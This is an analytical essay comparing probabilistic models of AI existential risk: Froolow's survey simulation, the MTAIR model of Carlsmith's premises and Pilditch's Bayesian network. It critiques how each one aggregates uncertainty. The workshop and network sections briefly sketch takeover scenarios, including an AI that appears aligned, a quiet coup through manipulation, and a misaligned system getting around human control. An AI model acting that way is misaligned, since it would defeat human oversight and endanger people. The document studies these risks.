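Sandberg and colleagues had good reason to look beyond the mean because they were asking a different question. They studied the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the lifetime of a civilisation. Published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million. When they randomly combined published values for the factors, the resulting estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below one.

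Each estimate is an expected number, so it can be a fraction. If the expected number is N, the chance that the galaxy has no civilisations is about e^(−N). This chance is about 99% when N is 0.01 and less than one in 10⁴³ when N is 100. A synthetic estimate of a billion civilisations raises the mean enormously but does not reduce the chance of an empty galaxy under the low estimates. The mean can therefore be 53 million even though the chance of an empty galaxy is roughly 30%.

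Bates illustrates this with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, or none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. A commenter agreed that this explains the Fermi paradox but thought it did not fit AI risk. If God's coin decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the probability of extinction is 18%, the mean of the two.

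The Drake equation can also answer a question like the one in the prize contest. Suppose someone bets on whether a randomly chosen star has a detectable civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues take the galaxy to have 300 billion stars, so a mean of 53 million civilisations gives a chance of about one in 5,700. The median of 100 describes a typical synthetic estimate better, but it would give badly wrong betting odds of one in three billion. The Future Fund's question about one catastrophe on one planet is closer to the bet on a single star.

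### Whether a run is a possible world

Bates's main defence was that people should plan differently for different worlds. He gave the example of someone who buys a house in an area where the average risk of an electrical fire is 10% a year. The owner then learns that one electrician wired some of the houses badly, giving them a 50% risk, while the rest have a risk of only 1%. The owner should first find out who wired the house, then save money on insurance if it is safe, or rewire or sell it if it is dangerous.

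The example works because Smith either wired the house or did not, and somebody can check. The survey contains no fact that would show which of the 5,000 runs is closest to the truth. A commenter explained this difference by imagining two respondents who both give a 50% chance of surviving advanced AI. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and that the two are equally likely.

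Both respondents would write 50% on the form, so surveying only people who think like the first would produce the same simulation as surveying only people who think like the second. But research on how hard alignment is could greatly change the second respondent's estimate without changing the first's. The spread in Bates's results comes from differences between people's answers and leaves out each person's own uncertainty, so it could be much wider or much narrower than the range of worlds that research might distinguish.

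Even a real division into worlds would not settle which safety work is worthwhile. The commenter from the FTX Foundation imagined that a quarter of experts were almost certain that aligned AI would not be much harder to build, while the rest were almost certain that it would be. If the difficulty is fixed, safety work may achieve little in either world. But the same survey answers could also arise if alignment is easy for well-funded laboratories and nearly impossible for everyone else. The experts would then be disagreeing about who will be able to build AGI, which governments could influence.

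Bates acknowledges that his result depends on the survey reflecting reality, and describes the 1.6% as what people interested in AI believe once he has corrected for uncertainty. But he told a commenter that almost everyone in the survey put the overall risk above 1.6%. When he asked them directly, their answers averaged 23.2%. He compares this gap to the Fermi paradox, where researchers had also missed the effect of uncertainty. However, for a single event, uncertainty about independent links doesn't change the mean, so it can't explain why nearly all the respondents would be too pessimistic.

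### Shared optimism and pessimism

Bates called the assumption that people's answers are independent the biggest limitation of the essay. The commenter who raised it imagined two equally credible respondents, one who says 10% for every link and one who says 99%. Their answers imply total risks of one in a million and 94%, respectively. If one of them is right about everything, the probability is the average of the two totals, 47%. The simulation instead mixes their answers link by link, which gives a mean of 2.6%.

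The simulation also does not update the forecast for each step when earlier steps happen. If the first step happens, the odds that the pessimist is right rise from even to about ten to one, so the forecast for the next step should rise to about 91% instead of staying at 54.5%, as it does in the simulation.

At a commenter's suggestion, Bates analyzed the real survey with each person's answers kept together. The table compares this method with the two he had already used.

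| Method | Two invented respondents: ordinary mean | Two invented respondents: geometric mean of odds | Survey: ordinary mean | Survey: geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average each link, then multiply | 2.6% | 20.6% | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then average the totals | 47% | 0.4% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix people's answers, multiply, then average the runs | 2.6% | 0.1% | 9.65% | 1.6% |

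Keeping each person's answers together raises the ordinary mean from 9.65% to 17.3%, so the respondents tended to be optimistic or pessimistic across several links. The comparison is inexact because some people skipped questions, but the difference is large. The 17.3% mean is also slightly above the Future Fund's 15%, so someone who trusted these respondents and weighted them equally would have no reason to lower the fund's estimate.

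The geometric mean of odds gives anything from 1.6% to 18.7% for the same survey. It is high when applied to individual links because it gives great weight to answers near 100%. Those answers have less effect on totals, since someone who answers 99.99% on one link and 50% on another has a total of at most 50%. The mean is low when applied to totals because one very low answer can make a person's total tiny, and the mean gives tiny totals great weight.

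Neither way of interpreting the survey justifies the 1.6%. If the runs are possible worlds, the probability of catastrophe is their ordinary mean, 9.65%, or more once the model allows for dependence between links. If the answers are opinions to merge, the natural inputs are the 42 people's totals, not thousands of combinations that nobody believes. One defender of the geometric mean of odds made this argument, and thought assuming independence was a worse mistake than choosing the wrong average. His method gives 2.3%, still below the fund's 3% threshold. The dispute is therefore between 2.3%, if the 42 totals are opinions to merge, and 17.3%, if they are competing hypotheses, one of which may be right.

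In the example with two respondents, Bates thinks the geometric answer of 0.4% is a better summary than the ordinary mean of 47%, because the ordinary mean treats the optimist's one in a million as if it were about 1%. This loses information about the optimist's opinion, but it hardly matters for a bet. If the optimist has a 50% chance of being right, changing their estimate from one in a million to 1% raises the overall probability by only half a percentage point.

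He also defended the assumption of independence with a table of correlations between the survey answers. More of the correlations were statistically significant than chance would produce, but most of these involved the question about alignment, and he thought his conclusion would still hold. This reassured the commenter who had raised the problem, but not another reader, who suggested measuring correlations between the logarithms of the probabilities because the model multiplies the probabilities together.

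In reply, Bates counted the answers below 10%. Five people gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, one gave four, and the other 32 gave none. He thought this was some evidence of shared optimism but not enough to change his conclusion. The evidence looks stronger when compared with chance. If the 19 low answers had fallen at random among the 252 answers on the forms, about 13 people would have given exactly one, and the expected number giving three or more would be 0.3. In the survey, three people gave three or more, and they gave over half of the low answers.

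Mixing different respondents' answers puts low answers into a larger share of the estimates. Only 24% of respondents gave any answer below 10%, but at least 37% of the simulated runs should include one if few people skipped questions. Many of the simulation's low-risk worlds therefore combine an optimist's answer to one question with other people's answers to the rest.

Mixing could still be the better method if the dependence came from mistakes. Someone who misunderstood the whole survey might give six answers that were too low for the same reason, and separating them would limit the damage to any one estimate. But if a person answers low throughout because they have a coherent view of how AI will develop, their answers should stay together. The survey has too little information about respondents' reasons to tell these cases apart. Bates estimated that ignoring dependence might lower his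 result by about half, which he did not consider decisive when the uncertainty covers an order of magnitude. But correcting for dependence would move the ordinary mean from well below the fund's estimate to slightly above it.

### A few very low answers

A commenter also asked whether the most extreme answers largely determined the result. Professional forecasters often remove outliers before combining their estimates. There was more reason to do so here because anyone from the forums could take the survey, including people who had thought little about AI risk or were unused to giving probabilities.

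Bates reran the simulation without the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, about four from each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk worlds still outnumbered high-risk ones, but far fewer worlds had a very low risk. He thanked the commenter for finding an important limitation he had overlooked.

Trimming both ends raises the result because replacing an answer of 1% with 60% multiplies an estimate by 60, while replacing 99% with 60% lowers it by only about 40%. After trimming, only the containment link still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. Bates acknowledged that the method he borrowed from research on alien civilisations does not really apply to uncertainty that narrow.

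Froolow was not convinced that forecasters know the other steps so precisely. In cancer research, a trial may suggest that a drug is 50% better than its competitors while leaving a real possibility that it is no better. He would be surprised if people understood nearly every step towards an AI catastrophe better than doctors understand a drug after a clinical trial.

This is a good reason to keep a wide distribution for each link, but it doesn't justify letting about four answers determine its lower end. The lowest answers could come from people who had unusual insight or who misread the question, and a simulation based on only 42 respondents cannot show which. Even by Bates's preferred average, the trimmed result is close to the fund's 7% threshold for the smaller prize and well above the 3% needed for the full award.

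## The MTAIR project's numerical model of Carlsmith's argument

In August 2023, ten months after Froolow's essay, the MTAIR project published its own simulation of Carlsmith's six premises. Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander describe it in *A model based approach to AI existential risk*. Martin and Englander had worked on the project's original map. Chrisman is the chief technology officer of Lumina and leads the development of its program Analytica. The article warmly recommends Analytica and explains how to get a free copy, so it is partly an advertisement, but the arithmetic is simple enough to check without the program.

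The model has about 150 objects, and readers could run it in a web browser. A user sets a probability for each premise with a slider, and the model multiplies the probabilities. In one example in the article, the result is 0.37%, which the authors expect many AI safety specialists to find extremely optimistic.

The MTAIR researchers wanted a tool that would help people with opposite views find out where they disagree. They cite as a precedent a long dispute over what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan.

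### Fitting curves to the reviewers' answers

The second-order distributions come from the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The article dates their reviews to August 2022, but Carlsmith had posted most of them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added two later. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The user chooses whose probabilities to start from. They can be the user's own, Carlsmith's, one reviewer's, or the median of all the reviewers on each premise.
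2. For each premise, the model converts the reviewers' answers to log-odds and measures their variance.
3. It builds a logit-normal distribution with that variance, and with its median at the value the user chose.
4. It draws one value for each premise, independently of the others, and multiplies the six.
5. It repeats the draw many times to get a distribution for the joint probability.

Froolow's simulation could only sample from answers that people had given. A fitted curve also covers values between and beyond those answers, which makes better use of the estimates from about ten reviewers. The curve for whether APS systems will be feasible in time is almost flat, so nearly all probabilities are about equally likely. The curve for the last premise has most of its weight close to 100%.

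But a few unusual answers can make a fitted curve much wider. On the alignment premise, the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1%, while nine other reviewers gave between 15% and 80%. The standard deviation of the log-odds is about 2.5 with Thorstad's answer and about 1 without it. For a curve with a median of 60%, the range within one standard deviation of the median is 11% to 95% with his answer and 36% to 80% without it. Thorstad's answer therefore accounts for most of the width, though he may have seen something that the others missed.

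The model can also give one person's estimates the same spread as the reviewers' estimates. The MTAIR researchers say this means being uncertain about one's own beliefs, which may not seem far-fetched when the events have almost no precedent. They suggest treating the spread as a sign of how far new information could move someone's opinion. But, as with Froolow's survey, disagreement among other people is a poor measure of how far one person's opinion could move.

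### What the model reports

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* puts the median among the reviewers at 9.15%. This appears to be the product of the median answers for the six premises, which comes to roughly 9% or 10% depending on how one handles incomplete reviews. Nine reviewers gave a usable number for every premise. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers separately gives a median of 3.5%, with individual results ranging from about 0.00002% for Thorstad to 44% for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

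The article describes the upper tail twice. In the first graph, which is centred on the median of all reviewers and uses their spread, 10% of the distribution is above 17% and 5% is above 27%. In a later graph, half of the distribution is below 1% and 10% is above 15%. For that graph the article mentions only unnamed "selected experts", so the two graphs probably use different groups of reviewers. They do not contradict each other, since the article gives no median for the first graph, and 15% and 17% are close enough for the random draws to explain some of the difference.

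The authors interpret these figures as shares of experts, so that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%. But the model's independent draws produce synthetic estimates, not the views of actual reviewers. Two of the nine reviewers with complete answers (22%) have a product above 27%, compared with 5% of the fitted distribution. With only nine people, this gap could be chance.

Averaging the nine reviewers' answers to each question and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. The reviewers, like the people in Froolow's survey, tended to be optimistic or pessimistic about several premises at once, and independent draws lose that pattern. The MTAIR researchers concede that the covariances are probably not zero, but their model cannot represent them.

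### The apparent fall in risk

A separate setting lets the user start from one set of estimates and gradually widen the distributions, applying the same variance in log-odds to all six premises. Starting from Carlsmith's figures, the joint probability is 5% with no second-order uncertainty. As the distributions widen, the median falls to about 0.75% at the edge of the project's graph and would keep falling beyond it. Eventually even the 75th percentile starts to drop.

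The mean moves much less. It falls because the model holds each premise's median fixed. If the model held each premise's mean fixed instead, the mean of the product would not change with independent draws. The article calls the fall very slight. With a standard deviation of 2 in the log-odds of every premise, the mean of Carlsmith's product falls from 5.1% to about 4.1%.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander conclude that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion for anyone who wants a single probability of catastrophe or has to decide based on expected value, since both depend on the mean. They therefore reject the most striking part of Froolow's result, although they describe their method of building the distributions as similar to his. They overstate one point when they write that the median of a product falls whatever the shape of the distributions, because with some shapes the median of a short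 chain rises.

They contrast this with the Fermi paradox, where adding uncertainty changes the answer. In one version of an earlier Analytica model, described in Lumina's *Where is everybody?*, adding uncertainty raises the chance that the galaxy has no other detectable civilisation from practically zero to 48%.

### Adding arguments from outside the chain

The model does not stop at the six premises. Its authors call Carlsmith's argument an inside view, because it estimates a risk from the steps that would lead to it. An outside view compares the risk with similar cases, known as a reference class. The article discusses five of these:

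- **A second species.** Humans displaced other animals largely because of their intelligence, so machines that are more intelligent than people might displace humans. The authors trace this argument to Alan Turing in the 1950s and think it has had more scrutiny than Carlsmith's detailed premises.
- **Arguments for existential risk.** Past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, even when they had detailed arguments behind them. One cause may be "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once somebody warns them.
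- **The most important century.** If people should reason as though they were a random sample of everyone who ever lives, it would be surprising to find themselves in the century that decides humanity's future. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replies that growth is already near its highest rate ever and cannot continue for more than a few thousand years, so the present is an unusual time anyway.
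- **Futurism.** Long-range forecasters get little feedback, and arguments about AI alignment often depend on abstract concepts.
- **Transformative technologies.** People have often overestimated how much a new technology would change the world, including in earlier periods of excitement about AI.

The second-species argument raises the estimate of risk, while the track records of existential-risk arguments, futurism and technology forecasts mostly lower it. The argument about the century could raise or lower it.

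The user reads about the five classes and then enters a credence for each of two broad outside-view framings; no formula turns the classes into a probability. The scale runs from 0, meaning that the considerations imply no risk, to 1, meaning that they imply certain catastrophe. The user also sets weights for each reviewer, for each framing, and for Carlsmith's chain relative to the outside view as a whole. If this last weight is 3, for example, the chain counts three times as much as the outside view.

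If the model takes an ordinary weighted average of the chain's estimate and the outside view, the effect of that last weight is easy to calculate. The example below uses Carlsmith's 5% for the chain and invented figures for the outside view.

| Outside view | Chain weighted 3 to 1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 27.5% |

Changing the weights from 3:1 to equal moves the result by a quarter of the distance between the two estimates. A sceptic and a pessimist who both want more weight on the outside view can therefore end up further apart. With equal weights, the result ranges from 3% to 27.5% without any change to the six premises, so two credences that the user enters may matter more than all the curves fitted to the reviewers' answers.

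### What could justify a weight

Research on combining forecasts usually treats a weight as a measure of trust. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), for instance, defines it as an expert's quality as judged by whoever combines the forecasts. This definition gives no reason to trust Carlsmith's chain three times as much as an analogy with evolution.

A more exact interpretation comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

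P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does, the risk is about one in a million. The correction matters most when the original estimate is tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would hardly change Carlsmith's 5%, but a 25% or 50% chance could change it a lot.

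On this interpretation, a weight of 3 to 1 means a 75% probability that Carlsmith's argument is sound, and equal weights mean 50%. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting this probability into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculations are correct. With invented values of 90%, 80% and 99%, the product is 71%, or about 2.5 to 1. The three values are still guesses, but people can debate each one separately.

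The formula also shows a problem with the MTAIR model's inputs. The outside-view estimate should be the probability of catastrophe if Carlsmith's argument fails. The poor record of futurists is a reason to doubt the argument, so it should lower the weight on the chain, but it does not supply that probability. Someone who enters it as a low probability of catastrophe is treating doubt about the argument as evidence of safety.

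A reviewer could also count the same consideration twice. One who distrusts long-range forecasts has probably lowered some of the six probabilities already, and the outside view would then lower the result again. The second-species argument risks double counting in the other direction, raising the result too far, because Carlsmith's premises also rely on the idea that intelligence brings power.

Weights can sometimes be based on experts' track records. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes Cooke's proposal to test experts with a preliminary exercise and give more weight to those whose answers are well calibrated and informative. But performance scores usually need known outcomes, which *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) warns may not be available when the opinions have to be combined. For AI takeover, the outcome would be known too late to help weight the forecasts.

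The nearest substitute is accuracy on shorter-term questions. For its sceptical reference classes, the MTAIR article quotes participants in a 2022 tournament that asked superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. One superforecaster team expected AI to plateau again this decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and specialists had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely.

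This is a good reason to trust the argument from past AI plateaus less than the MTAIR article did in 2023. It does not show whose takeover estimates to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short questions and beliefs about long-term risks. For now, the weight on the chain is a personal judgement. A user can see the consequences of that judgement in the model but can't use the model to check whether it is reasonable.

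### Criticism from a workshop

In a comment under the article, one author reported on a workshop with fellows from PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. The participants wanted to weight the chain and the outside view equally, while the model gave the outside view less weight by default. They pointed out that financial markets did not seem to expect AI to transform the world soon, and that the arguments about alignment had not been widely scrutinised. Most of their criticism, though, was about the premises.

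The participants thought that the fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, did not fit several ways in which AI might take over. People might hand power to a system that only appears aligned, and it could then gain resources legally. A system might also carry out a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure, with no visible disaster before the end. A forecaster who expects a quiet coup can give the fourth premise a low probability, but this makes the joint probability too low. If the forecaster instead counts the takeover itself as the damage, the fifth premise adds little. The participants were also unsure whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

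Several of them wanted to split the third premise, that alignment is hard, into the question of how likely developers are to build misaligned APS systems and the question of how difficult it is to build aligned ones. The answers can differ, because a careful company might find aligned systems quite easy to build while careless competitors go on producing dangerous ones. The participants added that the premise doesn't adequately cover whether developers would detect misalignment, which would affect what they deploy.

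If both kinds of developer exist, aligned systems may be operating alongside misaligned ones, and they could help with defence. The third premise does not rule this out. Anyone estimating the fourth and fifth premises therefore has to average over very different worlds. The workshop described four of them, and the numbers here are invented:

| World | Probability after premise 3 | Chance of $1 trillion in damage | Chance of takeover after the damage |
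|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems already help with defence | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Early warnings bring a strong response without them | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| A misaligned system improves too fast for any response | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Progress is slow, but every system is misaligned | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The average for the fourth premise is 57.5%. Once the damage has happened, the more dangerous worlds become more likely, so the average for the fifth premise is 47.5%. A forecaster who kept the original weights would put it at 36.5%. Few people could do this calculation in their heads while moving a slider, and the model records only a single probability for each premise, so users can't tell whether a forecaster attempted it.

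The participants also found the term "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested replacing it with skills that researchers can measure, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which those skills arrive could affect the risk. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might try to manipulate people so clumsily that they notice, which would serve as a warning. A highly capable system with little understanding of the world might still take a single very dangerous action, such as designing and releasing a biological weapon.

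Forecasts for the first premise have a similar problem with definitions. Most published forecasts concern AGI, often defined by tests of human-level performance on many tasks. A system could pass tests whose tasks each take a person less than a minute and still lack most of what makes an APS system dangerous. Anyone starting from an AGI forecast has to adjust for this difference, and the participants thought existing AGI models offered no easy way to do so.

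Readers of the article also argued about whether it had produced a model of takeover. One thought that an economist would distinguish a model from survey results, and would want to see the incentives of AI companies, regulators and hackers, and how each responds to the others. The reply was that explicit models suit the technical questions, while political ones need expert judgement. No equation can predict whether Iran's leaders will decide to build nuclear weapons, for example, and analysts who study such decisions consult experts and run war games.

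## Pilditch's Bayesian network for the worldview prize

Froolow and the MTAIR researchers kept a chain of premises and put distributions on its links. Toby Pilditch's essay *AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, which he entered in the Future Fund's contest on 1 November 2022, replaces the chain with a Bayesian network of eleven propositions and runs a Monte Carlo simulation on it.

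Pilditch studies how people reason under uncertainty. His later report, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024), cites experiments in which people both overestimated and underestimated the effect of dependencies between pieces of evidence. In the contest essay, he says he is an expert on modelling complex inference problems but not on AI. He took many of his arguments and some of his numbers from other writers, and wanted to show a better way to combine them.

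### Chains, common effects and common causes

Pilditch builds up his method from a small example about whether anybody will build AGI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and, if it is, an 80% chance that somebody builds it. Nobody can build it if it is not feasible, so the probability that somebody builds AGI in this two-link chain is 30% × 80%, or 24%.

He then adds a second cause, which is whether people have an incentive to build it. An event with more than one direct cause is a common effect. Pilditch gives the incentive a probability of 60%. If building is feasible, the chance that somebody does it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without it:

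P(built) = 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 16.8%

Pilditch concludes that the 24% was a systematic overestimate, caused by leaving the assumption about incentives hidden. But the total fell because the two calculations use different probabilities that AGI will be built if it is feasible. The first uses 80%, while the second implies 56% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%). The example doesn't show which is wrong.

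Splitting a link doesn't change the total if the inputs are consistent. If the chance of building AGI were 100% with the incentive and 50% without it, the average would be 80% and the total would still be 24%. Someone who thought the two chances were 95% and 90% would get 27.9%, so splitting a link can also raise an estimate. Splitting is still useful, because a person who gives 80% and then 56% for the same event learns that at least one answer needs more thought. Carlsmith had warned of errors in both directions. Extra premises tend to lower the product when people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, but a short argument can hide how many things have to happen.

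The 16.8% also depends on the incentive being independent of feasibility. If people were more likely to want AGI once it was feasible to build, say 80% likely, the total would be 21.9%.

Pilditch's third structure is a common cause, a proposition that affects two or more others. For example, an incentive to build AGI would probably also be an incentive to deploy it. He illustrates the danger of ignoring such links with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who pointed out that a report was no stronger for reaching him by two routes. Pilditch concludes that people who overlook a common cause are likely to be overconfident. This is correct for evidence, but a shared cause usually has a different effect on events that must all happen, as his network shows.

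### The eleven propositions

Pilditch bases the network's layout on research into how people judge guilt in court, where a suspect needs a motive, the means and an opportunity. An AGI's motive is a misaligned goal, its means is enough power to cause an existential catastrophe, and its opportunity is the ability to get around human control. Pilditch adds two more conditions, that the AGI exists and that people want it.

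In the table, "setting" means the wider system in which people use the AGI, such as an army or an economy. The probabilities are Pilditch's central values for 2070.

| Proposition | Direct causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** the hardware and money for an AGI are available | None | 65% |
| **Design:** a workable design exists, with planning and strategic awareness | None | 65% |
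| **Opacity:** users cannot recognise an AGI's dangerous features | None | 50% |
| **Blindness:** users do not understand the setting well enough to notice misuse | None | 40% |
| **Susceptibility:** the setting offers enough levers for a catastrophe | None | 20% |
| **Motive:** the AGI has misaligned goals | Design, blindness | 80% with blindness, 60% without |
| **Opportunity:** the AGI can get around human control | Design, blindness | 80% with blindness, 60% without |
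| **Means:** the AGI has enough power | Design, susceptibility | About 100% |
| **Incentive:** people want to build and deploy the AGI | Opacity, motive, opportunity, means | 1% to 80% |
| **Existence:** somebody builds the AGI | Feasibility, design, incentive | 95% with incentive, 50% without |
| **Catastrophe** | Motive, opportunity, means, existence, incentive | 95% with incentive, 10% without |

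A catastrophe requires motive, opportunity, means and existence together. All four are impossible without a workable design, so their figures apply only if there is one. Means also requires a susceptible setting, and existence requires feasibility.

The incentive table is the most complicated. If the AGI's features are opaque, the probability of an incentive is 80%, regardless of how dangerous the AGI is. If users can see its features, the probability is 1% for an AGI that is misaligned and uncontrollable, 60% for one that is misaligned and powerful but controllable, and 30% for one that is aligned but powerful and uncontrollable.

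The six tables have 68 rows, and 43 of them give a probability of 0% because a necessary condition is missing. With the five starting probabilities, the model needs 73 numbers. Without the arrows, a modeller would have to assign probabilities to all 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of the eleven propositions.

### Following one shared cause

Design has arrows to both motive and opportunity. Consider first the cases in which a workable design exists. Users are blind to the setting 40% of the time, so the probability of misaligned goals is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60%, or 68%. The probability that the AGI can get around control is also 68%. The chance of both is

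0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 47.2%

Multiplying 68% by 68% gives 46.2%, so the influence of blindness on both propositions makes little difference.

The shared design matters much more. Because a design exists only 65% of the time, the overall probabilities of misaligned goals and of getting around control are each 44.2%. The probability of both is 65% × 47.2%, or 30.7%, because a design makes both possible at once. Multiplying the two overall probabilities would wrongly give 19.5%.

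Ignoring this common cause would therefore make the risk look too low, whereas in Lincoln's case ignoring a common cause made the evidence look too strong. Pilditch's network accounts for the dependence automatically. A chain of probabilities does too if the forecaster conditions each step on the earlier ones. The probabilities are then 65% for a design, 68% for misaligned goals given the design, and 69.4% for getting around control given both, which again multiply to 30.7%.

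In the incentive table, the probability moves in the opposite direction. The average probability of an incentive is 58% when a workable design exists, but it drops to 40.5% if the AGI is also misaligned, powerful and able to get around control, because people can see the danger half of the time.

### Where the numbers came from

Pilditch colour-coded the tables by how well supported each number was. Green entries, such as the zeros, follow from logic. Yellow entries draw on existing analyses that he applied in a new way. Orange entries are his placeholders for questions that experts had not yet studied, which he recommended for further research.

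Two of the network's borrowed probabilities fit their propositions poorly. The 65% for feasibility comes from work such as Cotra's on AI timelines, and the 65% for design comes from Carlsmith. But Carlsmith's 65% is the probability that building APS systems will be both possible and affordable, which already covers design and feasibility. He also describes Cotra's result as a probability of more than 65% that somebody develops transformative AI by 2070, which requires more than affordable hardware. The network treats feasibility and design as independent, so the probability that both hold is only 42%. If that probability were 65%, every estimate of AGI or catastrophe by 2070 would be about 1.5 times as high.

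The 95% for a catastrophe has a similar problem. Pilditch says it matches Carlsmith's estimate for the activation of a misaligned AGI, but Carlsmith's 95% is for his sixth premise, which assumes that people have already lost control permanently. In the network, the same number covers the whole path from an AGI with motive, means and opportunity to the catastrophe. Carlsmith's containment link covers people fighting back after the first serious damage. The network has no separate step for this, so its figures for susceptibility and control must include any such resistance.

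### The simulation

Pilditch wrote the program in R and published it with the essay. It has two loops: one steps through the years, and the other runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws for each year. The starting probabilities rise linearly to their 2070 values and then keep rising at a similar rate, while their uncertainty grows.

Each of the five starting probabilities has a standard deviation of 14.16 percentage points in 2070. Most of the uncertain entries in the tables have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the rest have 5. Pilditch picked these widths to cover a broad range of opinion. The widths in the MTAIR model were instead fitted to a set of expert answers.

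| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI | 31.55% ± 10.02 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| Misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe | 1.68% ± 1.25 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| Catastrophe, given that somebody has built AGI | 5.32% ± 3.42 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

The central result for 2070 is easy to reproduce by hand. A design, feasibility and a susceptible setting have a joint probability of 65% × 65% × 20%, or 8.45%. Multiplying by 47.2% for motive and opportunity leaves 4.0%. An AGI this dangerous has a 40.5% chance of being wanted, so the remaining factor is

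0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 39.5%

The two terms cover the cases with and without an incentive, and each multiplies the chance that somebody builds the AGI by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The final product is 1.58%, close to the simulation's 1.68%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from inputs near 0%, whose random draws have more room to go up than down. As with independent links in a chain, the second-order uncertainty hardly moves the mean, so the low estimate comes from the central values.

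The result given AGI is the 1.68% divided by the 31.55% chance that somebody builds it. Fixing one proposition in this way also changes the probabilities of the others. Among cases where AGI is feasible and a design exists, learning that somebody has built AGI raises the probability that people had an incentive from 58% to 73%.

Pilditch notes that the 1.68% is very similar to Froolow's 1.6%, but the similarity is misleading because Froolow's figure is a geometric mean of odds and assumes that AGI exists. Pilditch's 5.32% is more comparable to Froolow's ordinary mean of 9.65%.

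### What the plus-or-minus figures measure

Each plus-or-minus figure is one standard deviation of the 10,000 simulated results, so it measures their spread rather than the sampling error in their average. For a standard deviation of 1.25 points, that sampling error is only about 0.01 points.

Two standard deviations below 1.68% would be a negative probability, so the results cannot follow a symmetrical bell curve and must have a longer tail on the high side. The usual rule that about two thirds of results lie within one standard deviation is therefore only a rough guide.

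The scatter also depends on the widths that Pilditch chose for the inputs. A more cautious modeller could double those widths and report a much larger plus-or-minus figure from the same evidence. None of the figures account for doubts about the network's arrows, such as whether seeing a danger would stop people from building the AGI.

Pilditch told the judges that they could use the upper end of each range if they preferred, and warned that this would move many of the estimates across the prize thresholds. It does so for only one of Beckstead's three questions. The risk given AGI by 2070 rises from 5.32% to 8.74%, which crosses the 7% threshold. For AGI by 2043, the fund's own figure was 20% and the threshold was 10%. Pilditch's estimate is 5.61%, and even the upper end of his range, 8.26%, is below the threshold. For AGI by 2100, his 58% is almost the same as the fund's 60%.

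### Which inputs matter

The essay leaves sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects the result, to future work. Its tables are detailed enough for a simple version here, which moves each starting probability up and down by one standard deviation while keeping every other input at its central value.

| Input varied | Range | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070, given AGI |
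|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Susceptibility | 6% to 34% | 0.5% to 2.7% | 1.4% to 8.4% |
| Opacity | 36% to 64% | 1.2% to 2.0% | 3.9% to 5.9% |
| Feasibility | 51% to 79% | 1.2% to 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Design | 51% to 79% | 1.2% to 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Blindness | 26% to 54% | 1.4% to 1.7% | 4.5% to 5.4% |

Susceptibility has by far the largest effect and is one of the inputs with the least research behind it. Pilditch says it could rise if the world's systems become more connected, which would give an AGI more to seize, or fall if earlier shocks lead countries to separate them. He says his range allows for values as high as 50%. At 50%, the risk given AGI by 2070 would be about 12%, not far below the fund's 15%.

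Doubling the probability of either design or susceptibility would double the risk by 2070, even though design has four arrows leading out of it and susceptibility has one. Design's four arrows act as gates that open together, so its probability enters the final product only once. Pilditch expected a proposition that feeds several parts of an argument to have more influence than one of its effects, but susceptibility matters more here because its uncertainty is large compared with its central value.

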